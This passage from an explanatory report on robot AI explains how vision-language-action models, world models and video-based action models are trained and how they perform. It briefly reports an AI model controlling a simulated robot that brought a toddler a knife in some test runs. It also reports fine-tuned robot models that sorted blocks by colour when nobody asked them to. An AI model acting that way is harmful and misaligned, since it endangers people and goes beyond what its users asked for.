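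Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found a similar separation with more attempts. They put five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. They also report that the models often misunderstood their surroundings, so a model may have known that toddlers shouldn't have knives without realizing that it was bringing one to a toddler.

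Making a model state its prediction before it acts doesn't reliably close the gap either. Xu and colleagues ran the DeepPHY games with and without an instruction to predict the result of each move. The instruction raised Claude Opus 4's success rate from 7% to 13% on the ball-placing puzzles, but lowered it from 72% to 51% on puzzles about removing blocks at the right moment. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of their own predictions.

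### Which version survives

An agent doesn't need stated knowledge to act well. Herbert collected cans without any, question-answering scores poorly predicted how well the policies in *VLM4VLA* performed, and GPT-6.1-Sol built a stable tower in WorldLeague and then wrongly answered which order would be the most stable. The pot example suggests that stated knowledge isn't sufficient either. It can still be very useful, as the checks before sitting down were in HumanCLAW.

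The defensible version of the claim is that implicit prediction has to be part of the agent. The agent needs some information about what its body will do to the objects in front of it, and that information has to affect how it chooses to move. The main argument for this is that some mistakes are irreversible, so the agent has to judge those actions before trying them. The experiments are consistent with this version but don't prove it, because none of them looked inside a network for such predictions. This version also doesn't imply that the agent needs a separate model that generates pictures of the future.

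It is still unclear where the predictions come from. Generalist AI's view that they require physical interaction at scale has become harder to defend in its strongest form. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models held the top two places in Playground's index of robot policies in November, ahead of every architecture designed for robots. In WorldLeague too, the best general-purpose models achieved more goals than any robot-trained policy. Physical commonsense can't explain all of their lead, because these models also follow instructions better and notice more of their mistakes. Their harnesses also supply some of the motor control that they would otherwise have to learn.

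The argument makes a testable prediction. If foresight matters because stored routines don't cover every task, then disrupting what a policy's network encodes about the effects of its actions should reduce performance much more on unfamiliar tasks than on practised ones. If performance falls equally on both, the network was probably using that information as part of its routines.

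## How far do models trained on robot data get?

The best of these models now succeed about 99% of the time on short tasks they have practised. One model completed 56% of its attempts at household chores in 30 homes that were new to it. Another could use an unfamiliar air fryer, but only after a person had talked it through the steps. All three results come from the companies that built the models.

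*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) calls Google's RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. GPT-3 was the first language model to handle a wide variety of tasks without separate training for each. Robot models fell short of that standard for a long time, because developers usually had to fine-tune them again for every difficult job.

### How to make a VLA

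Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a current version of the recipe. Their model, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, has about five billion parameters. Leaving out some refinements, the steps are:

1. Start from a pretrained VLM. π0.7 uses a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which already connects the word "mug" with the look of a mug.
2. Collect demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control while it records its camera images, joint positions and commands. Annotators describe the whole task ("clean the kitchen") and each part of it ("open the fridge door").
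3. Add a way to output movements, and train the network to predict what the demonstrator did next.
4. Test the result on a robot and, in most projects, fine-tune it on more demonstrations of one particular job.

The third step amounts to making this average as large as possible:

E[ log π_θ(A | o, c) ]

Here A is the sequence of movements the demonstrator made next, o is what the robot had recently observed, and c is the instruction. π_θ is the policy with adjustable weights θ, and E is the average over all moments in the recordings. Training adjusts the weights so that the policy gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did. The formula does not measure whether the plate ended up in the rack.

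Not every developer takes the first step. Generalist trained GEN-1, its model from April 2026, from scratch on recordings of physical activity.

### Tokens or flow matching

RT-2 output its movements as tokens, the units in which language models produce text. Tokens help when demonstrators do the same task differently. Suppose half of them reach around a glass on the left and half on the right. A network trained to output one number with the smallest squared error will output the average, which goes through the glass. If the network instead assigns a probability to each token, it can give each side a probability of one half and sample one.

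The drawback is that movement takes many tokens. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per command. At 50 commands a second, one second of movement takes 700 tokens, and the model has to produce them one at a time. FAST, a method from January 2025, shortens the sequence by compressing the movement much as JPEG compresses a picture, keeping the broad shape and dropping fine detail. Physical Intelligence reports that FAST made training five times faster.

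Flow matching avoids tokens. The network learns to turn random noise into a movement by small steps, all numbers at once. In training, the developers mix a demonstrated movement with noise and ask the network which direction leads from the noise to the movement:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)z

L(θ) = E[ ‖ v_θ(A_τ, τ, o, c) − (A − z) ‖² ]

- A is the demonstrated sequence of movements, written as a list of numbers.
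- z is random noise, a list of the same length.
- τ is a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random for each training example. At 0 the mixture A_τ is pure noise, and at 1 it is the demonstrated movement.
- v_θ is the network's guess at the direction, given the mixture, τ, the observations o and the instruction c.
- A − z is the true direction.
- The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences, and E averages over the recordings, the noise and τ.

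For example, suppose a movement is a single number and the demonstrator moved the gripper 4 cm to the right, so A is 4. If the noise is −2 and τ is 0.5, the mixture is 1 and the correct direction is 4 − (−2) = 6. Half the way remains, so following that direction from the mixture gives 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, the demonstrated movement.

When the robot is running, the network has no demonstrated movement to aim at, so it starts from fresh noise, computes a direction, takes a small step that way and repeats. π0.7 takes five steps, half as many as the original π0. At first the input is nearly all noise, so the predicted direction is a blend of the left and right routes around the glass. As the mixture moves closer to one route, the prediction turns towards that route. Different starting noise can lead to a different route, but rarely to the one through the glass.

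Developers can combine the two methods. In π0.7, the large VLM learns from FAST tokens, while the action expert, a smaller network with 860 million parameters, learns by flow matching and takes the VLM's internal activations as input. During training, the action expert's errors don't change the VLM's weights. Ai and colleagues do this because learning from tokens is more stable. When the robot runs, the action expert produces movements quickly.

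### What an action chunk does

π0.7 outputs 50 commands at a time, which is one second of movement on most of its robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a new chunk based on newer images. It therefore updates its plan every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

Chunks give the network time to compute. Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training, so that each new chunk continues smoothly from the movement already under way. Chunks also reduce the number of separate decisions. At 50 commands a second, a one-minute task takes 3,000 commands, but only 120 chunks if the robot uses 25 commands from each.

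Executing commands in chunks slows the robot's reactions. If a plate slips just after the robot has started a chunk of 25 commands, the policy may not respond before the plate breaks.

### Why imitation drifts

Skilled demonstrators seldom make mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. A policy that copies the demonstrators will still make small errors, and these can build up because its actions affect its later inputs.

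Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the standard bound on this effect in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010):

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

T is the number of decisions in the task. J is the expected total penalty for an attempt, where each decision receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). π is the trained policy and π* is the demonstrator. ε is the average chance that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's in situations the demonstrator would reach.

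Total error can grow with the square of the task's length because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more decisions that can go wrong afterwards. In the worst case, the policy never recovers, and every later decision also counts as a mistake.

With 120 decisions and an ε of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 14.4, or about an eighth of the task. If a policy could recover from each mistake immediately, the extra cost would be about Tε, or 0.12. With 3,000 decisions and the same ε, T²ε is 9,000, which is more than the number of decisions, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. One reason to use chunks is that they reduce the number of decisions, though ε would rise because a whole chunk is harder to get right than a single command.

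The bound describes a worst case, and many tasks tolerate small errors. A robot can drop a block slightly off centre and still get it into a wide bowl. Arm movements are also continuous, so a policy never matches a demonstrator exactly, and its action can count as "different" only when it deviates by more than some tolerance.

### Corrections and practice

In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the imperfect policy act, asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, adding the answers to the training data, and repeating this over several rounds. Under their assumptions, the extra error then grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided a single mistake doesn't ruin the rest of the task.

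With a robot, a person can more easily watch and take over when something is about to go wrong. The recording then shows how to recover from a bad grip. The training data for π0.7 includes such interventions.

Reinforcement learning needs fewer demonstrations. The robot attempts the task, a person or a program judges the result, and training makes the actions that led to better results more likely. The policy learns from positions it reaches itself, including those its own errors caused, and can find better movements than the demonstrators did. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning in π\*0.6 to raise both the success rate and the number of successes per hour. GEN-1, which Generalist built partly with reinforcement learning, folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes. Generalist reports that GEN-1 can work faster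 than the people who demonstrated the task.

These methods usually produce a specialist for each task. With π0.7, Ai and colleagues tried to combine the specialists' skills in one model. They trained it on recordings of earlier models, including runs by the π\*0.6 specialists and runs that failed. Ordinary imitation would copy the failures too, so they labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot was making a mistake. When the robot runs, the prompt specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fast finish.

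Without further training for each task, π0.7 made espresso about as well as the specialists and got through more laundry and boxes per hour than they did. When Ai and colleagues left out either the robots' own recordings or the labels, performance fell on every task in that comparison. This fits the theory of drift, because a robot's own runs include the positions its errors lead to. But the specialists' runs also contain better movements than ordinary demonstrations, and the experiment doesn't separate the two benefits.

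### What more data has bought

π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data in 2024. Generalist AI trained GEN-0, released in November 2025, on 270,000 hours, and GEN-1 on more than half a million. Xiaomi's Xiaomi-Robotics-1, from July 2026, used over 100,000 hours.

These hours include different kinds of data. In its description of GEN-1, Generalist says it trained the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 without robot data, using recordings from people who wore inexpensive devices as they worked. GEN-1 first receives robot data during fine-tuning, so it has to learn to control the robot and do the task at the same time.

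With GEN-0, Generalist AI reported a scaling law, a formula that predicts how much a model improves with more data:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the model's error in predicting the next action on a given set of tasks after fine-tuning. D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If α were 0.2, a doubling would cut the error by 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as much data.

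A model with a smaller prediction error won't necessarily control a robot better, because an error of a few millimetres matters when inserting a plug but hardly matters when dropping a sock in a basket. So Generalist AI also ran blind comparisons on real robots. More pretraining raised the success rate when the company fine-tuned the models on only 5.6 hours of task data. But the highest rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining with more than 550 hours of task data.

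GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data per task for fine-tuning. Generalist compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The widely quoted rise from 64% to 99% matches the average of these three tasks. This is a large improvement, since failures fell from about one attempt in three to one in a hundred. But the tasks are repetitive, Generalist chose them, and the company acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task it has tried. Along with the change in data, GEN-1 had more computing power, new training methods, reinforcement learning and changes to how the model runs.

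Generalist also shows GEN-1 servicing more than 200 vacuums in a row and folding 200 boxes in a row without human help. A robot with a 99% success rate would complete 200 in a row about 13% of the time. The true rate on those tasks may therefore be higher, or Generalist may have shown its best runs.

More data can also make a policy worse. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry-folding demonstrations by quality and speed, and trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Adding the weaker demonstrations could lower performance when they weren't labelled for speed and quality, but with labels, performance kept improving even as the average quality of the data fell.

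The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks, π0.7 did much worse on short tasks it had not been trained on. Removing a random fifth reduced performance much less. Generalist AI likewise concludes from its comparisons that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its evidence is weaker because the best and worst prediction errors across the eight pretraining datasets it lists differ by less than 5%.

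### One demonstration

In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a robot could imitate a task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to the model's weights. A person performs the task with a pair of handheld grippers, which record camera images and their own motion. The recording goes into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot then attempts the task.

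GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening a zip, twisting the lid off a jar and taking money out of a wallet. Fine-tuning it with ten small weight updates, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, raised its success rate to 83%. Skills learned from a single demonstration were also more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

Generalist didn't train the model to learn from examples in this way. The pretraining data contained only continuous stretches of activity, with no sudden jump from a demonstration to a new attempt. Even so, the model could combine two demonstrations. Given one of unzipping a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence and added the movements in between. A demonstration recorded in a simulator also worked on a real robot, although the pretraining data included no simulations.

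A single demonstration may mainly show the model which of its many existing skills to use, rather than teach it a new one. The half a million hours of pretraining data cover homes, warehouses and factories, and probably include many examples of people opening jars. Generalist didn't choose the ten tasks to be absent from that data. It describes the process as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows", and the measurements support that reading, because the ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%.

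That would still be very useful, because a warehouse worker could show a robot what to do instead of waiting for engineers to train it. But GEN-1.5's ability to take on a new task would depend on how close the task is to activities it has seen.

One example seems to go further. Generalist fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl, and then gave the robot a dustpan. In some attempts, the robot used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. A search of almost 1.9 million recorded scenes found nothing very similar. However, Generalist shows only selected runs and gives no success rate.

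Improvisation can lead a model to do things it wasn't asked to do. Some models that Generalist had fine-tuned only to put one block into a bowl also sorted other blocks by colour. The company warns in its account of GEN-1 that unrequested actions can be a liability, since what counts as success depends on what the user wants.

### New rooms, robots and tasks

The clearest figure for how well robots work in unfamiliar rooms comes from a test in homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes in September. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they finished the whole task in 56% of attempts. A model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour managed 9%, so most of the success depended on those recordings. The test covered only a few kinds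 of chore.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. The robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, and π0.7 did this much more reliably than π0.5 and π0.6. The researchers admit that the training data is so varied that it is hard to tell how new an instruction is.

One of their experiments avoids this problem. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, so a robot that only repeated its training would fail. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models. For another reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, it also needed generated pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Those pictures come from a world model, a separate network covered in the next section.

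The strongest result for a new body involves folding shirts. π0.7 learned to do this on small, light arms. Ai and colleagues then ran it on a pair of much larger, heavier industrial arms, for which they had no laundry data. With the help of generated pictures, it succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had practiced with remote-controlled robots for an average of 375 hours, succeeded in 80.6% of their first attempts on the same arms.

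The robot also changed its technique. Operators of the small arms often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, while π0.7 gripped it from straight above on the large arms, which suits their shape better. This change is good evidence that the model had learned more than a fixed set of joint movements. It doesn't show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as people do, because the operators were using an unfamiliar and awkward machine. Both sizes of arm also had the same basic kind of two-fingered gripper, so a five-fingered hand would be a harder test.

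New tasks were harder. π0.7 could do some short ones straight away, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer takes up to five minutes and several stages, and Ai and colleagues found that simply asking the robot to do it did not work. A person had to give instructions one at a time: open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in. The researchers then trained a second model on these spoken instructions to give the same kind of guidance. With this model in place of the human coach, the robot did the task about as well as before.

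So π0.7 could already make most of the movements it needed but lacked a plan for combining them. In WorldLeague, by contrast, general-purpose models often had the right plan but couldn't get the robot to carry it out. This difference explains the interest in combining the two kinds of model. The air fryer was not completely new to π0.7, though. The robot data contained no examples of the task, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in datasets from other laboratories.

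### Where performance falls

Google DeepMind has published results for a wider range of movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced a VLA in July that controls an entire humanoid, including its legs and fingers. A smaller version can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives these figures from DeepMind's charts for the humanoid Apollo:

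| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The two light-bulb tasks use the same object, the same hand and nearly the same twisting motion. Unscrewing starts with the bulb already in its thread, so almost any turn in the right direction helps. To screw a bulb in, the robot first has to line it up with the socket, and a small tilt can jam it. The 56-percentage-point difference suggests that alignment and contact limit the robot more than recognizing the bulb or knowing which way to turn it. The floor results suggest another difficulty, because a humanoid has to crouch and keep its balance while it reaches down.

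DeepMind released its next version on November 10. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable VLA, with improved dexterity and reliability. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rose by 30 to 100% over the previous baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. If the gains in success are relative, a 30% rise could mean going from 40% to 52% or from 70% to 91%, so we can't infer from them how reliable the model is.

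The same report describes a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. It succeeded 96% of the time. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the job as a whole, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

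This is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because a real production line sets the sequence of the parts. But DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept pace with the line. It is also unclear whether the figure is for single parts or complete orders. The robot is much less reliable if it is for single parts, because it would then fill a ten-part order correctly only about 66% of the time, assuming errors are independent. Either way, the result measures reliability at one job with known parts, so it is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a different factory.

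Physical Intelligence's customers also still train for each job. In October, the company opened its latest models to outside developers, without naming a successor to π0.7 (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Customers upload demonstrations, fine-tune a model, test it on their own robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. They ran into problems such as an inside-out garment, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. One customer, Almond, needed four days of this process to get a two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges of spacers used in its own assembly.

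## Does an agent need to predict what its actions will cause?

For tasks it has practised, an agent apparently doesn't need to predict what its actions will cause. π0 learned to fold laundry by turning camera images directly into movements, without predicting what the cloth would look like afterwards. In some tests, robots that also predict the future have done better on unfamiliar tasks. But those tests are small, and they don't fully separate the benefit of predicting from the benefit of training on a lot of video.

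A world model, in the standard sense, predicts the next state from the current state and an action:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

A world model is a learned estimate of the transition P in the decision process described earlier. Researchers also use the term more loosely. According to the survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), some definitions require the model to generate video, some require it to take actions as input, and others favour predicting a compact summary of the scene over predicting images. The network that supplies π0.7 with pictures of the near future is a world model in a looser sense, because its pictures show what the scene should look like rather than what a particular movement would do.

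### Planning with a world model

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes a world model that was trained at Meta in two stages. In the first, an encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of each clip. It predicted a representation of each hidden part (a list of numbers that summarizes it) instead of the pixels, so the model can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

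Internet video doesn't record anyone's motor commands, so the second stage used a little under 62 hours of robot arm recordings, including failed attempts. With the encoder fixed, a smaller network learned to predict the representation of the next image from the current one and the gripper's position and movement. The result is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

The robot uses it to choose each movement as follows:

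1. A person supplies a picture of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup. The encoder turns this picture and the current camera image into representations.
2. The planner draws 800 random movements of up to about 13 cm.
3. The world model predicts the representation that would follow each movement.
4. The planner keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal and draws new ones around them. It does this ten times.
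5. The robot carries out the resulting movement, takes a new image and starts again.

In general, the planner can search over a sequence of T movements. It looks for the sequence that makes this quantity as small as possible:

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

- z and z_g are the representations of the current image and the goal picture.
- s is the current position of the gripper.
- P is the world model's prediction after all T movements.
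- The double bars with the 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, here over about 360,000 numbers.

In the reported timing tests, T was 1, so the planner looked only one movement ahead. That is enough for reaching, because each movement can bring the gripper closer, but not for moving a cup across a table. The goal picture shows both the cup and the gripper at the destination, and the quickest way to make the scene resemble it may be to move the empty gripper there. For pick-and-place tasks, Assran and colleagues therefore did part of the planning themselves by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner switched between them after a fixed number of movements.

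The table gives success rates on real robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. Octo is an earlier VLA that Assran and colleagues fine-tuned on the full set of recordings that the 62 hours came from.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
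| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for so little robot data, although Octo is a weak baseline by later standards. The robot succeeded more often when it had to grasp and place the box than when it only had to grasp it, so the two tests probably differed in difficulty. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked throughout the experiments. The model has to infer from the image which way is "left" and "forward" for the robot, often with the robot's base out of view.

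A robot can make up for rough predictions by looking again after every movement. In one test, the goal was 10 cm away, and the best-scoring movement was in the right direction but only about 5 cm long. The robot could cover the rest with its next movement. Errors like this matter more in a long plan, where each prediction starts from the previous one. A long plan is also much harder to search for, because even with only ten options per movement, a pick-and-place attempt of 18 movements has 10¹⁸ possible sequences.

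### Predicting the video and the movement together

A WAM avoids this search. It predicts a video of the task going well, along with the movements that would produce it. Ye and colleagues write DreamZero's policy as a product of two parts:

π(o′, a | o, c, q) = π(o′ | o, c, q) × π(a | o, o′, q)

o stands for the images so far, c for the instruction, q for the robot's joint positions, o′ for the future images and a for the future movements. The first part is the video prediction, and the second is the inverse problem described earlier. DreamZero learns both by flow matching, with noise added to the video as well as the movements.

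A person can therefore give the goal in words, and the robot gets 1.6 seconds of movement without comparing hundreds of candidates. But nothing in the process rejects a bad prediction. Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures began in the generated video, which the robot then followed closely.

Other WAMs divide the work differently. The system 1X (2026) built for its home humanoid, NEO, first generates a video, and a separate inverse model then turns the video into motor commands. In January 2026, generating one video took about 11 seconds, according to TestingCatalog's *1X unveils 1XWM world model for NEO robot platform*. 1X argues that VLMs learn to recognize and describe things more than to predict how they move. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) classifies WAMs by how they represent the scene, model its changes and produce actions,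 among other things. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a two-stage recipe, similar to Meta's, that most WAMs follow. The model first learns general dynamics from video without actions, then learns from recordings that include them.

### Results on real robots

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings from AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels, in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. The recordings were long and varied, with few repeated demonstrations. The team trained a second version on a public dataset for Franka, a single robot arm. They compared DreamZero with two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, which had already learned from much larger collections of robot data and were then trained further on the same recordings.

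| Test, in new places with new objects | Measure | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, practised tasks | Progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, unseen tasks | Progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, unseen tasks | Progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, unseen tasks | Full success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

Most of these figures are partial credit, and the VLAs earned some of theirs by reaching for an object and trying to grasp it regardless of the instruction. Only the last row counts completed tasks. Out of 40 attempts per model, that is nine successes for DreamZero, five for GR00T and three for π0.5. These numbers are too small to be sure of the ranking, and DreamZero still failed more than three-quarters of the time.

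DreamZero's lead also shrank after the models were fine-tuned on 12 to 40 hours of recorded demonstrations per task. It was still clearly ahead at packing fruit, but about level with the best VLA at folding shirts and clearing tables.

DreamZero can also learn from video that contains no robot commands. Ye and colleagues filmed 12 minutes of people doing nine of the unseen tasks and trained the model to predict those videos. Ordinary imitation couldn't have used this footage directly, because it needs recorded movements. DreamZero's progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, but the standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points, so chance could account for much of the gain.

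Runway, a company known for video generation, makes a similar bet with Praxis-1, a WAM with 27 billion parameters that it released with open weights on November 11. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports a success rate of 46.2% on NVIDIA's simulated RoboLab-120 benchmark, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. Much less evidence comes from real robots. Runway's partners have run the model on a humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot, but the results mostly appear in videos without success rates. O'Shei's *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (2026) gives one success rate: after 30 minutes of examples, a robot cleared a pile of planks in six out of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%.

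Runway also tested whether web video is as useful for pretraining as video of remote-controlled robots. In Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), models pretrained on 1,000 hours of either kind placed objects about 16 cm from the target after fine-tuning. The two kinds therefore seem equally useful, which helps developers because web video is plentiful. But more web video helped only a little. The error with 10 hours was about 18 cm, according to an estimate from the chart in *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a Korean summary. If another hundredfold increase cut the error by the same proportion, it would still be about 14 cm, which is far too much for loading a dishwasher.

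WAMs haven't always done better than VLAs. In WorldLeague, the two WAMs, like the three VLAs, achieved no more than three of the 60 goals.

### Is it the prediction that helps?

DreamZero differs from its rivals in several ways besides predicting video, including its size of 14 billion parameters. Size alone evidently doesn't explain its better results. Ye and colleagues trained VLAs of similar size on the same varied recordings, and these made no progress on simple pick-and-place tasks, while DreamZero reached 50% after an equally short training run.

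The video model that DreamZero started from is harder to rule out as an explanation. It had already learned how scenes change over time, while the VLAs started from models trained on still images and text. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two copies of the same video model, one to predict video and movements and the other to output only movements.

Two other results suggest that the quality of the prediction matters. A smaller, five-billion-parameter version of DreamZero reached only 21% on the same tasks because it more often generated false details and then acted on them. π0.7 needed generated pictures for the reversed microwave task.

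NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* presents another comparison as evidence for WAMs. A policy built from the Cosmos 3 world model succeeded in 36.8% of RoboLab tasks, compared with 28.1% for an otherwise identical policy built from an earlier stage of the model. The later model had also trained on robot actions from many domains, so the comparison mainly shows the value of that extra training, although NVIDIA attributes the gain to the architecture.

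A world model can also help without running on the robot. *WorldFoundry* (2026) distinguishes between using prediction to generate extra training data, as a training signal, and as part of live control. Developers also use world models to test policies. For *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, Runway ran eight policies inside a world model, and human evaluators who watched the results correctly identified the best and the worst. Runway tested only rankings, on tabletop tasks with one type of arm, so developers can't yet use the method to estimate how often a policy will succeed.

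The distinction matters because live prediction takes a lot of computing. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with a planner based on an earlier Cosmos model, which generates video. Choosing one movement took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and four minutes with Cosmos, even though the Cosmos planner considered only a tenth as many candidates. A pick-and-place attempt of 18 movements would take about five minutes of computing with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos, and the Cosmos planner never completed a pick-and-place task.

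DreamZero originally needed 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would have stood still most of the time. Ye and colleagues cut the computing time to 0.15 seconds on two of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, but VLAs can produce new movements about three times as often on consumer hardware.

Part of the speed-up came from not fully refining the video. DreamZero normally refines noise into video and movements in four steps. With only one step, its progress at clearing a table fell from 83% to 52%. Ye and colleagues then trained a version to produce clean movements while the predicted video was still mostly noise, and it reached 74% with one step. A robot can apparently act fairly well without a clear prediction of what will happen, at least on a task it has practised. Much of the benefit of predicting video may therefore come from what the network learns during training.

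### Videos that look right but break the rules

Video generators learn to produce images that look plausible, which doesn't guarantee that the events in them are possible. *MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the leading generators of the time, including Google's Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Alibaba's Wan 2.2. Each model received a picture and an instruction, and another AI model judged the resulting video against detailed criteria. People also checked some of the videos.

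The generators did best on physical commonsense, scoring 60% on sports scenes, but there were only 50 items in that category. They did much worse when a video had to stay consistent for longer. For example, a video could show someone arriving at the right room while the building changed around them. In one navigation result, 80.56% of the videos met the main success criterion, but only 20.83% met all the criteria.

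The study is a year old, so it is weak evidence about current generators. It is more relevant to DreamZero, because Ye and colleagues built it on Wan 2.1, an earlier version of a model the study tested. If a predicted video shows a plate passing through a prong of the dishwasher rack, the matching movement will push the real plate into the prong. The next camera image corrects the prediction only after the plate has hit the prong.

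Planning can make such errors more common. The planner picks the movement with the best predicted result, and sometimes that result looks best only because the prediction is wrong. Assran and colleagues kept each movement small because their training data included few large ones.

### Building a simulation of the scene

A conventional physics simulator has rules against objects passing through each other, but someone has to set up the scene. In *Asking the World*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an AI agent, which builds a simulation from a video and then experiments in it to answer questions.

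Suppose the video shows a game of billiards, and the question is what would have happened without the brown ball. The agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, first finds and tracks the balls. It then adjusts properties such as friction until the simulated balls move like the real ones, with the same kind of search that V-JEPA 2-AC uses to choose movements. If the simulation still doesn't match, the agent can change its assumptions, for example by treating an object as soft instead of rigid. Once the match is good enough, it deletes the brown ball and runs the simulation again to see what collisions occur.

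Zeng and colleagues tested the agent on two sets of computer-generated videos, CLEVRER (colliding solid objects) and ContPhy (mainly fluids, cloth and other deformable materials), and on 60 real videos. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Test | Gemini 3 Flash alone | GPT-5.5 | Agent with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 34.3 | 67.2 | 80.8 |
| ContPhy | 42.5 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
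| Real videos | 33.3 | 43.3 | 71.7 |

The comparison with Gemini alone is the most informative because the agent uses the same underlying model, and it roughly doubled Gemini's score on two of the three tests. The lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain because GPT-5.5 saw only eight frames of each video and could easily have missed a ball bouncing between two of them. GPT-5.5 still scored 6.5 points higher than the agent on ContPhy's questions about what would happen under changed conditions.

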